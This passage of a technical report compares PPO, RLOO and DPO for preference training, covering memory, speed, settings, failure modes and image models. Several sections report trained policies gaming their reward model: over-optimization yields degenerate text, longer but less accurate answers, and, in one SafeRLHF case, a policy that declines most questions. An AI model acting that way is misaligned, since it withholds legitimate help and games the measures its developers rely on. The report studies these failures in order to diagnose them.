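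For example, suppose an old policy gave responses A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.1, and the current policy gives them 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If the responses score 2, 1, 0 and 1, the average score has risen from 0.4 to 1.6. B is now below average, so RLOO should make it less likely. But if RLOO trains on the old policy's responses, B's baseline is 0.4 on average, so B gets an average advantage of +0.6 instead of −0.6, and the update makes it more likely. Generating more responses from the old policy wouldn't fix this, because the error is a bias.

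In principle, a developer can correct the bias by weighting each response by its current probability divided by its old one. A's weight would be 7 and C's about 0.14, so a few rare responses would dominate the estimate. These ratios become too extreme to use for long responses, so PPO and the clipped version of RLOO use clipped token ratios instead. Some bias remains, partly because the old policy also wrote the text before each token. Lanchantin and colleagues chose not to use clipped token ratios with GRPO because the usual justification for them assumes that each token has its own advantage.

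Tajwar and colleagues found that PPO did about as well on Min Length with eight updates per batch of responses as with one. A method that imitates the best responses, much like RAFT, improved with two updates per batch but got worse with many more, probably because repeated imitation keeps the policy close to the older version that generated the responses. They attribute the difference to PPO's clipping. Clipping can't be the full explanation, because PPO did get worse when each response was used after a longer delay, and it presumably clipped its updates in that test too.

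DPO's results also get worse if the responses are too old, even though its loss remains valid. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, responses up to 100 updates old were good enough for mathematics, but on Arena-Hard even a delay of 10 updates lowered the score. Allowing some delay makes it easier to generate responses while training the policy.

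## What does each method cost in memory, time and engineering?

For models of equal size, DPO needs half as much memory as PPO, and RLOO needs slightly more than DPO. Training time differs more, because PPO and RLOO can spend most of their time generating text, which offline DPO doesn't do.

### Memory for a 7-billion-parameter model

A trained parameter typically takes 16 bytes. The weight takes 2 bytes in a 16-bit format, and its gradient takes another 2. Training with Adam, the usual optimizer, adds a more precise 4-byte copy of the weight and two 4-byte running averages based on past gradients. A frozen parameter needs only its 2-byte weight. A 7-billion-parameter model therefore takes 112 GB if it is trained and 14 GB if it is frozen. In gigabytes, the totals are:

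| Method | Policy | Critic | Reward model | Reference model | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 112 | 112 | 14 | 14 | 252 |
| RLOO | 112 | – | 14 | 14 | 140 |
| DPO | 112 | – | – | 14 | 126 |

PPO needs at least four 80 GB GPUs, while RLOO and DPO need at least two. The real requirement is higher because the totals leave out activations (intermediate results kept for computing gradients) and the cache that stores results for earlier tokens during generation. With Llama 2 7B's architecture, this cache takes about 0.5 MB per token, so generating 64 responses of 1,000 tokens at once adds about 34 GB to PPO or RLOO.

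RLOO loads one model fewer than standard PPO, as Ahmadian and colleagues say. RLOO uses the policy, the reference model and the reward model, and PPO adds only the critic. *Aligning to What?* (Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the difference as two, although it lists the same three models for RLOO. The old policy doesn't count as another model, because PPO only stores its probabilities. The memory saving is larger than the model count suggests, since a trained critic takes as much memory as eight frozen models of the same size.

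Several changes reduce these totals (in GB):

| Change | PPO | RLOO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 252 | 140 | 126 |
| Critic with 1 billion parameters | 156 | 140 | 126 |
| Low-rank adapters | 44 | 29 | 15 |
| Reference log-probabilities computed in advance | – | – | 112 |
| Answer checker and no KL penalty | 224 | 112 | – |

A smaller critic removes most of PPO's memory disadvantage, but it can't start as a copy of a 7B reward model. Shrinking the reward model to 1B as well would reduce PPO's memory use to 144 GB.

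Low-rank adapters such as LoRA save the most memory. The table assumes they add 70 million parameters to each trained model, or 1% of its size. These take about 1.1 GB. The original weights stay frozen, so switching off the policy's adapter gives the reference model without using extra memory. PPO still needs separate 14 GB copies for the policy, critic and reward model. Adapters save much less time than memory, because every token still passes through the full model. Barnhart and colleagues used adapters for both DPO and RLOO on Llama 3 8B because full training wasn't feasible for them.

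DPO can also drop the reference model during training. It trains on fixed responses, so a developer can compute their reference log-probabilities once and save them. For 60,000 pairs, that is 120,000 numbers, or about half a megabyte. PPO and RLOO generate new responses as they train, so those log-probabilities can't be computed in advance. But in reasoning training with an answer checker and no KL penalty, PPO and RLOO need neither a reward model nor a reference model, and RLOO needs only the 112 GB for the policy.

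In June 2024, Hugging Face's *Putting RL back in RLHF* reported that RLOO used 50–70% less memory than PPO, depending on model size. The calculation above gives 44%. Including activations raises that figure somewhat, because the critic has its own, but removing a critic the same size as the policy can't save more than half the memory. Savings above half probably also come from differences in how the two programs ran.

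### Why generation takes so long

A model can process all the tokens of a finished response at once during training, but it has to generate a response one token at a time because each token depends on the ones before it. A 500-token response therefore takes 500 passes in sequence. Each pass reads all the weights from GPU memory, which takes about 7 milliseconds for a 7B model on a GPU that reads 2 TB per second, so the full response takes at least 3.5 seconds. Generating responses in large batches is much more efficient because one read of the weights can serve many responses.

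In experiments comparing DPO with PPO on Tülu 2 13B, PPO took three days to train and DPO took nine hours, even though DPO made three passes through its data and PPO made one. Generating responses took more than 95% of PPO's training time.

The same researchers tried generating responses to 512 prompts at a time instead of 64. This cut training time from 60 hours to 12 but lowered the average benchmark score from 61.7 to 61.1. The policy took eight gradient steps on each large batch, so most of the responses it trained on came from a slightly earlier version of itself.

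RLOO generates k responses per prompt, which adds sampling time, as Ahmadian and colleagues acknowledge. With 64 prompts and k = 4, it generates 256 responses, compared with 64 for PPO with one response per prompt. The GPU can generate them in parallel, so the time need not quadruple. In the Tülu 2 test, which used PPO, generating two responses instead of one for each of 512 prompts increased the total time from 12 hours to 16. A developer can also use fewer prompts with RLOO, so that it generates no more responses than PPO.

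### Measured speeds

Hugging Face found that RLOO ran twice as fast as PPO with a 1B Pythia model and up to three times as fast with a 6.9B one, with no loss of quality. With two samples per prompt (k = 2), GPT-4 preferred the 6.9B RLOO model's TL;DR summaries to the human-written ones 78.7% of the time, slightly above the best result Ahmadian and colleagues reported.

If generation takes 95% of the time, removing the critic's computation saves at most 5%, which can't explain a gain this large. RLOO also uses less memory, which leaves room for larger batches that speed up generation. These measurements come from one company's 2024 software and an experimental version of its PPO trainer, so the ratio may be quite different elsewhere.

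The choice of generation software can matter more than the choice between PPO and RLOO. In *Asynchronous RLHF*, Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that a 7B model generated text 12 times as fast with vLLM, a library built for generation, as with Hugging Face's transformers library, which is widely used for training.

Training times from different studies are hard to compare. On GSM8K, for example, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained a 1B model with online DPO in 218 minutes, while Kazemnejad and colleagues had earlier needed 864 minutes for a PPO run on comparable GPUs. Differences in software may explain some of that fourfold gap.

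### Generating and training at the same time

Synchronous training alternates between generating a batch and updating the policy. If some GPUs run vLLM and others run the training library, each group sits idle while the other works. Asynchronous training runs both steps at once. If generating a batch takes 60 seconds and training on it takes 40, alternating takes 100 seconds per batch and running them in parallel takes 60. The most this can save is half the time, when the two steps take equally long.

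The drawback is that the policy trains on stale responses, which were generated by an older version of itself. In the simplest scheme, they are one update old. The generating GPUs also need their own copy of the policy, which adds 14 GB for a 7B model.

Noukhovitch and colleagues tested asynchronous training with online DPO. They trained a Llama 3.1 8B chatbot on 100,000 samples using eight H100 GPUs. Asynchronous training took 38% less time than synchronous training, and both versions had a win rate of 57.2% against human-written answers. On GSM8K, asynchronous training reduced training time by 41%, from 218 minutes to 129, with accuracy of 52.6% compared with 52.2% for synchronous training. They describe the GSM8K run as 68% faster and the chatbot run as 38% faster, but the 68% is an increase in speed and the 38% is a reduction in time.

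The chatbot result is the fairer test because both the synchronous and asynchronous versions used vLLM. In the summarization experiments, only the asynchronous version used it, so part of the 25% gain with a 2.8B model came from better software. Noukhovitch and colleagues also say that well-optimized synchronous libraries would probably outperform their setup.

Running generation and training in parallel still wastes time if one is slower than the other. In the 2.8B run, training took twice as long as generation, so the generating GPU was idle half the time. That GPU then used the spare time to generate four responses per prompt, and the policy trained on the best and worst. This gave the policy a clearer signal, and it reached the same win rate with half as many updates, 2.5 times as fast as synchronous training, but it drifted further from its starting point.

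When generation is slower, the training GPUs can take extra gradient steps on each batch instead. With the 410M and 1B models, this raised the win rate for a given number of responses, but again increased the drift.

### Which methods tolerate stale responses?

Noukhovitch and colleagues compared PPO, RLOO and online DPO by training a 410M Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts. Each run generated enough responses for N updates, then made all N updates before generating more, so a larger N meant staler data. They used a 6.7B reward model instead of human judges to relabel the preference data and measure the final win rate.

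PPO did best with fresh responses, at N = 1, and barely changed at N = 2. At larger values of N, PPO and RLOO got much worse, while Online DPO declined far less and was the only one of the three to learn a reasonable amount at N = 64. Stale data mostly slowed PPO down, since its win rate at a given KL divergence stayed about the same.

Online DPO used two responses per prompt, so the experiments also included supervised fine-tuning on the better of two responses. That method did not tolerate stale data well either, which suggests that online DPO's advantage comes from contrasting a good response with a bad one.

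The result for RLOO is less certain. Noukhovitch and colleagues modified it to handle stale data better, and they report sampling only one response per prompt, although the leave-one-out baseline needs at least two. The models were also small. Online DPO tolerated stale data better as the policy grew from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, but a larger reward model didn't help. The other methods might also become more tolerant with a larger policy.

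Later research has focused on reasoning models trained with GRPO. *GAC* (2026) reports that GRPO lost accuracy across seven reasoning benchmarks at a staleness setting of 16 and collapsed at 32. With the paper's gradient-stabilizing method, Qwen3-8B averaged 53.7% at a setting of 16, compared with 53.8% when trained on fresh responses. Earlier corrections for staleness scored four to five points lower.

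*Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues) traces the instability of REINFORCE and GRPO on very stale data to extreme probability ratios between the new and old policies. RLOO has the same weakness if it uses these ratios.

Group baselines cause a further delay. GRPO and RLOO can't compute an advantage until every response in the group is finished, so one long answer holds up the rest. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this wait makes GRPO's data staler. PPO can use each response as soon as it is finished, because its baseline comes from the critic. In asynchronous training on long tasks, a critic may therefore make up for some of the time it adds.

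*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the delay while a response is being written from the delay while it waits to be used, and its method rejects responses partly on that basis. Long responses tend to be the stalest because they take longest to write. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) simulates this link between length and delay, and its modified GRPO outperformed ordinary GRPO and other asynchronous methods on Qwen3 models. Neither paper shows whether online DPO keeps its advantage on long reasoning tasks.

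### Costs outside the main run

In the Tülu 2 13B experiments, training PPO's reward model took about ten hours, slightly longer than the entire DPO run. A developer can reuse the reward model in later runs, but each new PPO or RLOO run must generate new responses. PPO's sensitivity to its settings makes repeated runs more likely. Ten three-day PPO runs take a month, compared with just under four days for ten DPO runs.

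Human labels can cost more than the computation. At the $5 per comparison that Mikhailov and colleagues paid, 60,000 pairs would cost $300,000 with any of the methods. If the hardware for each Tülu 2 run rented for $250 an hour, the reward model and one PPO run would cost about $20,500, and one DPO run about $2,250. The difference would pay for only about 3,650 human comparisons. If PPO or RLOO gets noticeably more from the same labels, the extra computation may be worth the money. When a language model supplies cheap labels, computation makes up more of the budget and DPO's saving matters more.

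Engineering time is harder to estimate. Offline DPO needs little beyond ordinary fine-tuning code, while PPO and RLOO have to coordinate generation, scoring and training, and repeatedly copy new weights to the GPUs that generate responses. Ready-made tools such as Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer* reduce this work but don't rule out subtle faults. When the Tülu 2 researchers first increased the generation batch, PPO became severely unstable because the program computed the critic's predictions only once for the whole batch, so they were out of date by the later updates. Recomputing them before each update fixed the problem.

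RLOO has also had implementation problems. Hugging Face found that its software gave the same tokens slightly different probabilities during generation and training when it used bf16, a 16-bit number format. These rounding errors triggered clipping as if the policy had changed, which removed the gradient for about 3% of the data in PPO but 20–40% in RLOO, because that version of RLOO used one probability ratio for the whole response. Independent errors of 5% per token would typically add up to about 36% over a 53-token summary, well outside the usual clipping range.

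## What has to be tuned, and how does each method fail?

PPO has the most settings, and poor choices can leave the policy worse than it was before training. RLOO has no critic or λ to tune but adds k, the number of responses per prompt. Offline DPO mainly needs a learning rate, β, the number of passes through the data and a suitable reference model. All three can over-optimize, even though DPO has no separate reward model to exploit.

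### PPO's settings depend on each other

PPO worked well in two 2024 studies with quite different settings. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* gives the values for Tülu 2 13B, and Xu and colleagues give those for Llama-2-7B and Code Llama:

| Setting | Tülu 2 13B | Llama-2-7B and Code Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Policy learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.00001 |
| Critic learning rate | Same, with a loss weight of 0.1 | 0.000005 |
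| KL penalty β | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| λ | 0.95 | 1 |
| Responses per batch | 64 | 512 |
| Gradient steps per batch | 1 | 4 |
| Passes through the prompts | 1 | 5 for dialogue, 16 for code |
| Sampling temperature | 0.7 | 1 |

Xu and colleagues used a learning rate ten times as high. Their larger batches and normalized critic values may have made that rate workable, so copying one setting from either column without the rest is risky.

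The effect of β also depends on the scale of the reward. With Xu and colleagues' reward of 10 for a correct program and β = 0.1, a KL divergence of 20 gives a penalty of 2, a fifth of the reward. If the reward for a correct program were 1, the same penalty would be twice the reward.

The Tülu 2 researchers tried up to three passes through the prompts. More than one pass brought no improvement and occasionally made training collapse. Reusing each batch for several passes also made training unstable. Xu and colleagues made many more passes through the prompts, but they kept the checkpoint that scored best on validation data, so a late decline would not have affected their results.

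The clip range is probably PPO's least important setting for language models. The usual value is 0.2, and Ahmadian and colleagues found that turning clipping off did not worsen results.

### What rescued PPO on programming problems

Xu and colleagues started from a plain version of PPO with a batch size of 64 and added three changes one after another. The dialogue scores come from a reward model that they didn't use in training, and the dialogue policy was Llama-2-7B. The other columns give the percentage of APPS programming problems that Code Llama 34B solved with at least one of five programs:

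| Version | Dialogue score | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.532 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Plain PPO, batch of 64 | 0.706 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| With advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| With a larger batch too | 0.716 | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| With a moving reference model too | 0.718 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

Plain PPO cut the model's ability on introductory problems by more than half but achieved most of the possible gain on dialogue, so testing on dialogue alone would not have revealed the failure.

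Advantage normalization, which Huang and colleagues also used, brought performance on introductory problems back to about the starting level. Without it, rewards of 0 and 10 can produce very large updates on the rare occasions when a program passes.

A larger batch is more likely to contain one of these rare successes. If one program in a hundred passes, a batch of 64 contains no passing program about 53% of the time, and a batch of 512 about 0.6% of the time. Normalizing a batch with no passing program is risky because it magnifies differences that come only from the critic's errors and the KL penalty.

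The last change slowly moves the reference model's weights towards the policy's, using an exponential moving average. Xu and colleagues explain that a fixed reference can hold the policy too close to its starting point on hard tasks. A moving reference limits how fast the policy drifts but not how far. This is reasonable when tests supply the reward, but it weakens the protection against over-optimization when the reward comes from a learned model. On dialogue, the moving reference added only 0.002.

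Xu and colleagues added the changes in a fixed order, so the table doesn't show what each would achieve alone. For example, a large batch might have made plain PPO work without normalization.

### How much β matters

Xu and colleagues also varied β for both PPO and DPO, using a 7B Llama model for dialogue and Code Llama 13B for APPS. The APPS figures are averages across all difficulty levels:

| β | PPO, dialogue | DPO, dialogue | PPO, APPS (%) | DPO, APPS (%) |
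|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.705 | – | 13.0 | – |
| 0.05 | 0.720 | 0.609 | 14.1 | 12.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.718 | 0.611 | 15.1 | 12.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.629 | 0.597 | 14.9 | 12.3 |

DPO has no result at β = 0 because its loss is then a constant and the policy learns nothing. Its scores barely changed between β = 0.05 and 0.2. For PPO on dialogue, doubling β from 0.1 to 0.2 removed about half of the gain over supervised fine-tuning, while removing the penalty (β = 0) lowered scores very little. Selecting the best checkpoint may explain why removing the penalty had so little effect, since stopping early also limits drift.

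In the larger search by Spangher and colleagues, the best runs tended to use small learning rates, low sampling temperatures and, by their account, weak KL penalties. They reason that a developer can limit either the size of each step or the distance from the starting model, but that limiting both may restrict the policy too much.

Their list of best settings supports the first part of this better than the second. For sixteen of the methods on three tasks, 33 of the 48 best runs used a learning rate of 0.0000001, the lowest value tested, and none used the highest, 0.00001. Since the lowest rate was so often the best, an even lower one might have done better. The best runs were split almost evenly among the KL weights, with 17 at 0.05, 16 at 0.1 and 15 at 0.3.

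The advantage of a weak penalty is clearer for the policy-gradient methods. REINFORCE with a baseline did best with a penalty of 0.05 on all three tasks, and PPO did best at 0.05 or 0.1. Online DPO, however, did best at 0.3 on two tasks. The claim that small steps and a strong penalty over-constrain training is therefore plausible for PPO and REINFORCE, but it shouldn't be treated as a general rule.

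### RLOO has fewer settings

Ahmadian and colleagues tried three learning rates for RLOO and chose 0.000001, again the lowest. They took two gradient steps per batch and used these other settings:

| Setting | TL;DR, Pythia | HH, Pythia | HH, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty β | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Responses per prompt k | 2 or 4 | 2 or 4 | 2 or 4 |
| Batch size for generation | 512 | 512 | 2,048 |
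| Batch size for each update | 256 | 256 | 2,048 |
| Length of training | 600 steps | 393 steps | 2 passes |

Spangher and colleagues tested GRPO, a close relative of RLOO, with 10, 20 and 50 responses per prompt. The best runs used 20 on two tasks and 10 on the third.

To see how RLOO responds to β, Ahmadian and colleagues used RLOO to train Pythia on HH with k = 2 and compared the results with those of RAFT, which imitates only the best response. At β = 0.1, the two methods drifted equally far from the reference model, but RLOO earned a higher reward. At 0.25, 0.5 and 1, RAFT earned a lower reward than RLOO and drifted further.

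This happens because a larger penalty weight β can change which response RAFT ranks first, but RAFT then trains the model to imitate that response at full weight. RLOO also uses the penalty to set the size and direction of its update, so it can lower the probability of a response that has become too likely.

RLOO also did better than RAFT in the reward-noise test, mainly when the noise had a standard deviation of 3 or 5 rather than 1. Both tests compared RLOO only with RAFT, so they don't show that RLOO is less sensitive than PPO or DPO.

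The noise was also a kind that RLOO handles easily, because independent errors cancel on average, although they make its gradient noisier. But if a reward model consistently overrates long answers, its errors all favor length, and more samples won't remove them.

### DPO depends on its reference model and stopping point

The Tülu 2 researchers tested DPO with β values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and learning rates of 5×10⁻⁶, 5×10⁻⁷ and 5×10⁻⁸. The middle value of each worked best, with three passes through the data. Xu and colleagues used β = 0.1, a learning rate of 1×10⁻⁶ and two passes for dialogue. For code, they stopped after one pass because the model had already got worse.

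In DPO, the number of training steps can matter more than a tenfold difference in β. Suppose 88% of labellers prefer one response, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2. DPO's target for the gap between the two log-ratios is then 2/β, or 20 at β = 0.1 and 200 at β = 0.01. If the policy takes small steps for a few passes, the gap will probably stay well below 200, so at such a low β the learning rate and the number of passes are the main limits on drift.

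Lowering β mainly changes when each pair's weight starts to fall. It has less effect on the size of the updates because the Adam optimizer rescales gradients by their recent size, which largely cancels the constant factor of β in the gradient.

The choice of reference model can make a much bigger difference. On APPS, DPO solved 0.24% of problems with the pretrained Code Llama 13B as its reference and 12.8% with the fine-tuned version. PPO solved 13.8% and 15.1%, respectively. The fine-tuned model was closer to the preference data, and Xu and colleagues take the result as evidence that DPO suffers more than PPO does from a mismatch between the model and the data. This supports Rafailov and colleagues' practice of first fine-tuning on the chosen responses when the preference pairs come from another source.

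DPO can be easy to run with well-matched data. In *StatLLaMA*, Zeng and Huang (2026) specialized the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 for statistics and found DPO better and more consistent than GRPO. Gemini, a stronger model, generated their preference pairs with clear differences between chosen and rejected responses, which suits DPO, so the result may not extend to noisier labels.

They also found that fine-tuning the preference-trained model on question-answering data could make it lose earlier abilities, so they had to keep this last stage extremely light.

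### Over-optimization with a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured over-optimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on its judgements. They then optimized policies against the smaller models and scored the policies' outputs with the gold model. As optimization continued, the scores from the smaller models kept rising, while the gold scores rose and then fell.

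For reinforcement learning, they fitted the change in the gold score with

R(d) = d(a − c log d), where d = √KL

Here KL is the divergence from the starting policy, and a and c are constants that depend on the reward model. For example, with a = 1 and c = 0.4, the gold score peaks at about 1.8 when KL is 20, falls to about 0.8 at 100, and returns to its starting level near 150. The peak was higher with larger reward models and more training data.

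One can therefore get a better result by stopping near the peak or by improving the reward model so that the peak is higher. In their experiments, adding a KL penalty didn't give a better gold score at the same divergence, and acted much like stopping earlier. That fits Xu and colleagues' good dialogue result at β = 0 with the best checkpoint.

Xu and colleagues give an example of how training data can create the reward-model flaw that PPO exploits. On SafeRLHF, they removed pairs in which both responses were unsafe, and PPO's helpfulness score rose from 1.69 to 5.88. When they also removed pairs in which both were safe, the score fell to −8.04, although 94.9% of responses were safe. The remaining pairs taught the reward model only about safety, and refusing is always safe, so the policy often declined to answer. DPO trained on the same pairs scored −2.86.

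In that case, the PPO policy did what the reward model scored highly. A larger β might have reduced the effect, but putting the helpfulness comparisons back fixed the problem.

Over-optimization can also produce obviously broken text. Besides the summary that repeated one fragment, Spangher and colleagues show one that contains only the letter "A" and another in clipped phrases that includes "nonetheless nonetheless". They recommend checking reward curves against win rates.

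### Over-optimization without one

DPO's implicit reward is also an estimate from limited data, so it can be wrong about responses outside the dataset. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), by Rafailov and others, tested DPO, IPO and SLiC on summarization. As the policy moved away from the reference model, its win rate rose and then fell, much as it does with an explicit reward model. The decline often began before the first pass through the data was complete.

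Worsening responses are harder to notice in DPO than in PPO or RLOO. The DPO loss can keep improving because the policy separates the chosen and rejected responses more widely, even while the responses it would generate get worse. Offline DPO generates no text during training, so its normal output doesn't reveal the problem. Developers need to save several checkpoints, generate answers from each and compare them using a judge that did not label the data.

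Offline DPO's performance also declined in Guo and colleagues' summarization experiment, but only after nearly five passes. When the decline starts evidently depends on the model and settings, so a number of passes that was safe in one experiment can't be assumed safe in another.

### Changes in length

Response length can drift in either direction. On HH, Ahmadian and colleagues' DPO model wrote much longer answers than their RLOO model, and their PPO model wrote much shorter ones. DPO's answers may be long partly because its implicit reward sums log-ratios over tokens. If training raises the log-probability of each token by 0.02, the sum rises by 2 for a 100-token response and by 8 for a 400-token response. When the chosen responses are usually longer, DPO can widen the margin between chosen and rejected responses by making the features of long answers more likely.

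The KL penalty in PPO and RLOO instead favours shorter answers. With an average drift of 0.05 per token and β = 0.1, the penalty is 1 for a 200-token answer and 0.1 for a 20-token answer. The penalty can't fully explain the short PPO answers, because RLOO had the same one. A reward model that favours length can also outweigh the penalty.

The share of responses cut off at the length limit is worth plotting separately from average length, however a developer handles them. The Tülu 2 researchers gave such responses a reward of −10, while Huang and colleagues used −1. Ahmadian and colleagues instead removed prompts that were so long that they left little room for an answer.

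### Loss of diversity

The objective itself causes some loss of diversity. In the example of four responses with rewards of 2, 1, 0 and 1, the best policy at β = 1 is about as varied as an even choice among 3.2 responses. At β = 0.1, it has almost no variety.

The loss is less useful when several responses are equally good. The best policy would keep all of them in their original proportions, but the penalty for dropping some is small. If two good responses were equally likely, the penalty for giving only one is β log 2, or about 0.07 at β = 0.1. Sampling noise can easily push the policy towards one of them, and with β = 0 nothing in the objective restores the other.

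Measuring diversity is surprisingly difficult. Ahmadian and colleagues calculated the share of distinct tokens and distinct token pairs in the answers to HH prompts:

| Method | Tokens per answer | Distinct tokens | Distinct pairs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 16.5 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 40.4 |
| Token-level policy gradient | 39.1 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 39.0 |
| REINFORCE with a running average | 47.2 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 27.2 |
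| RLOO, k = 2 | 58.6 | 0.11 | 0.44 | 29.2 |
| RLOO, k = 4 | 60.6 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 27.6 |
| DPO | 104.4 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 33.8 |

The longer a method's answers, the lower its diversity score. Longer texts repeat common words more, so these scores are almost no evidence of whether one method narrows the policy more than another. A better test would be to generate several answers to each prompt, cut them to the same length and measure how much they differ.

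The perplexity column is more informative. Higher perplexity means that a model assigns lower probability to the labellers' chosen responses in the test set. PPO's perplexity is higher than DPO's, so a low probability for chosen responses can have causes other than the likelihood displacement seen in DPO. PPO can also make these responses less likely by shifting probability to others that score better.

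Entropy, the spread of the policy's choices for the next token, takes little compute to monitor during PPO or RLOO. A sudden change from its starting level matters more than the level, which isn't a warning by itself because it can be low even before preference training. At that stage, Ahmadian and colleagues' Llama model gave about 60% of the probability to its top token after the start of an answer, and over 90% to the top 16. The change can be a rise as well as a fall, as in the REINFORCE++ run whose responses became longer and more random while its scores fell.

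### Critics that fall behind

A poor critic can make PPO's policy worse even with a perfect reward. RLOO and DPO avoid this failure because they don't train a critic. A poor critic caused both PPO's collapse on long mathematical solutions and the instability of the Tülu 2 runs with large generation batches.

There is no standard learning rate for the critic. Xu and colleagues used half the policy's rate, whereas Shen and colleagues used five times the policy's rate for reasoning models. A slow critic does less damage in Xu and colleagues' setup than it would at a lower λ, because they set λ to 1, where a critic that lags behind the policy adds noise but no bias.

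A developer can detect this by comparing the critic's predictions at several points in the response with the final reward. A low average error doesn't rule it out, because the critic may be accurate near the end and useless at the start.

### What to watch during training

No single curve is enough to diagnose a bad run. The table gives the most likely cause of each pattern and a sensible first response:

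| What changes | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises but the independent win rate falls | Over-optimization | Return to an earlier checkpoint, then inspect the reward model's errors |
| Reward and KL divergence both stay nearly flat | Learning rate too low or β too high | Lower β, then try a higher learning rate |
| KL divergence jumps | Updates too large | Lower the learning rate and take fewer steps per batch |
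| Answers grow steadily longer | Reward model or labels favour length | Compare answers of equal length, then balance the preference data |
| Answers suddenly get shorter in PPO | Biased critic | Train the critic before the policy and check λ |
| More answers reach the length limit | Policy has not learned to stop | Check the end marker and padding, then penalize unfinished answers |
| Entropy falls sharply and text repeats | Policy has collapsed onto a few responses | Return to an earlier checkpoint and lower the learning rate |
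| Entropy rises and text becomes incoherent | Noisy or unstable updates | Lower the learning rate and use a larger batch |
| Chosen log-probability falls in DPO | Likelihood displacement | Read new samples, then remove very similar pairs or add a fine-tuning loss |
| Critic's error stays high | Critic is learning too slowly or using old predictions | Recompute its predictions before each update and raise its learning rate |

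## Do the results hold for models that read or generate images?

Developers have applied PPO, RLOO and DPO to models that read images, and versions of all three exist for models that generate images. Most of the experiments compare variants of a single method, so they give little evidence on which of the three is best. They give more evidence about two problems that images make worse. Reward models often miss errors that a person would notice by looking at the image, and a model trained with DPO can learn which response to prefer without using the image.

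### What changes when the prompt includes an image

A vision-language model takes an image m and a text prompt x and generates a text response y. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors, which the language model processes along with the prompt. The policy is now π(y|m, x), and the training objectives otherwise stay the same.

*Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the original purpose of preference training for multimodal language models as reducing hallucination, in which a model describes something that the image doesn't show. In an example from *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023), LLaVA, an open vision–language model, was asked the gender of the person riding a motorcycle. It answered that the rider was a woman, but nobody was riding the motorcycle.

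Sun and colleagues attribute part of the problem to supervised fine-tuning. Whoever writes the demonstration answers doesn't know which details the model can detect in the image. If an answer mentions a detail that the model can't detect, training on that answer teaches the model to guess. Comparisons between the model's own responses can discourage such guesses.

Three benchmarks appear in most of the experiments:

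- MMHal-Bench has 96 questions in eight categories, and a judge model scores each answer from 0 to 6.
- Object HalBench measures how often a description mentions an object that isn't in the image.
- AMBER also measures this, and adds coverage, the share of the objects in the image that the description mentions.

Coverage matters because a model can reduce its hallucinations by saying less. Sun and colleagues, who created MMHal-Bench, warn that short or evasive answers can score well on it.

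### Reward models that miss hallucinations

Sun and colleagues trained LLaVA-RLHF with PPO in 2023 and describe it as the first vision–language model trained on human feedback in this way. Labellers compared 10,000 pairs of responses for about $3,000. They chose the response with fewer hallucinations and considered helpfulness only to break ties.

The reward model started as a copy of the fine-tuned policy, so it probably had the same difficulty reading images. In early runs it sometimes failed to detect hallucinations, and PPO trained the policy to raise its score by writing longer answers instead of more accurate ones. Longer answers tend to contain more hallucinations because they make more claims.

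To guard against this, Sun and colleagues gave the reward model extra facts: five human-written captions for most images, and written explanations of the correct answer for some questions. The reward model received these facts both when it was trained on the comparisons and when it scored the policy's responses. It could then compare claims with text, which it processed better than images. In addition to using this score, they penalized length and wrong answers to yes/no and multiple-choice questions.

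The results for the 7B policy were:

| Training | Reward model | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-Bench | MMBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | – | 86.3 | 1.8 | 52.1 |
| PPO | 7B | 87.8 | 1.8 | 50.8 |
| PPO | 13B | 93.4 | 1.8 | 48.9 |
| PPO with facts and penalties | 13B | 94.1 | 2.1 | 51.4 |

LLaVA-Bench uses GPT-4 to rate chat answers, and MMBench is a multiple-choice test of general ability. Without the guard, replacing the 7B reward model with a 13B one raised the LLaVA-Bench score by 5.6 points but didn't reduce hallucination, which looks like over-optimization. GPT-4 may favor longer answers, as the reward model does.

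Together, the captions and the two penalties raised the score on MMHal-Bench, a 96-question benchmark, by 0.3, a modest gain on a six-point scale. The experiment doesn't separate their effects. The captions came from existing annotated datasets, so a developer training on ordinary users' photos would first have to obtain captions for them.

PPO didn't fully fix the motorcycle answer either. The trained model correctly identified the motorcycle as parked, but its answer still included a long discussion of the rider's possible gender.

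Sun and colleagues also used their reward model to filter LLaVA's fine-tuning data, removing 30%, 50% or 70% of the examples and training on the rest. LLaVA-Bench scores stayed between 81.2 and 81.8, close to the original 81.0, and hallucination barely changed. They suggest that imitating good answers can't teach the model which of its own statements are false, though the reward model may also have been too weak to choose good data.

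### How DPO can ignore the image

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but the policy can still learn a shortcut. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny, a 3B vision–language model, on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the run with every image removed from the training data. The model trained without images did about as well on MMHal-Bench as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

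Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, show how this can happen by splitting the policy's preference into two parts. Let ℓ(y) = log π(y|m, x) − log π(y|x), which measures how much the image raises the probability of a response. Then

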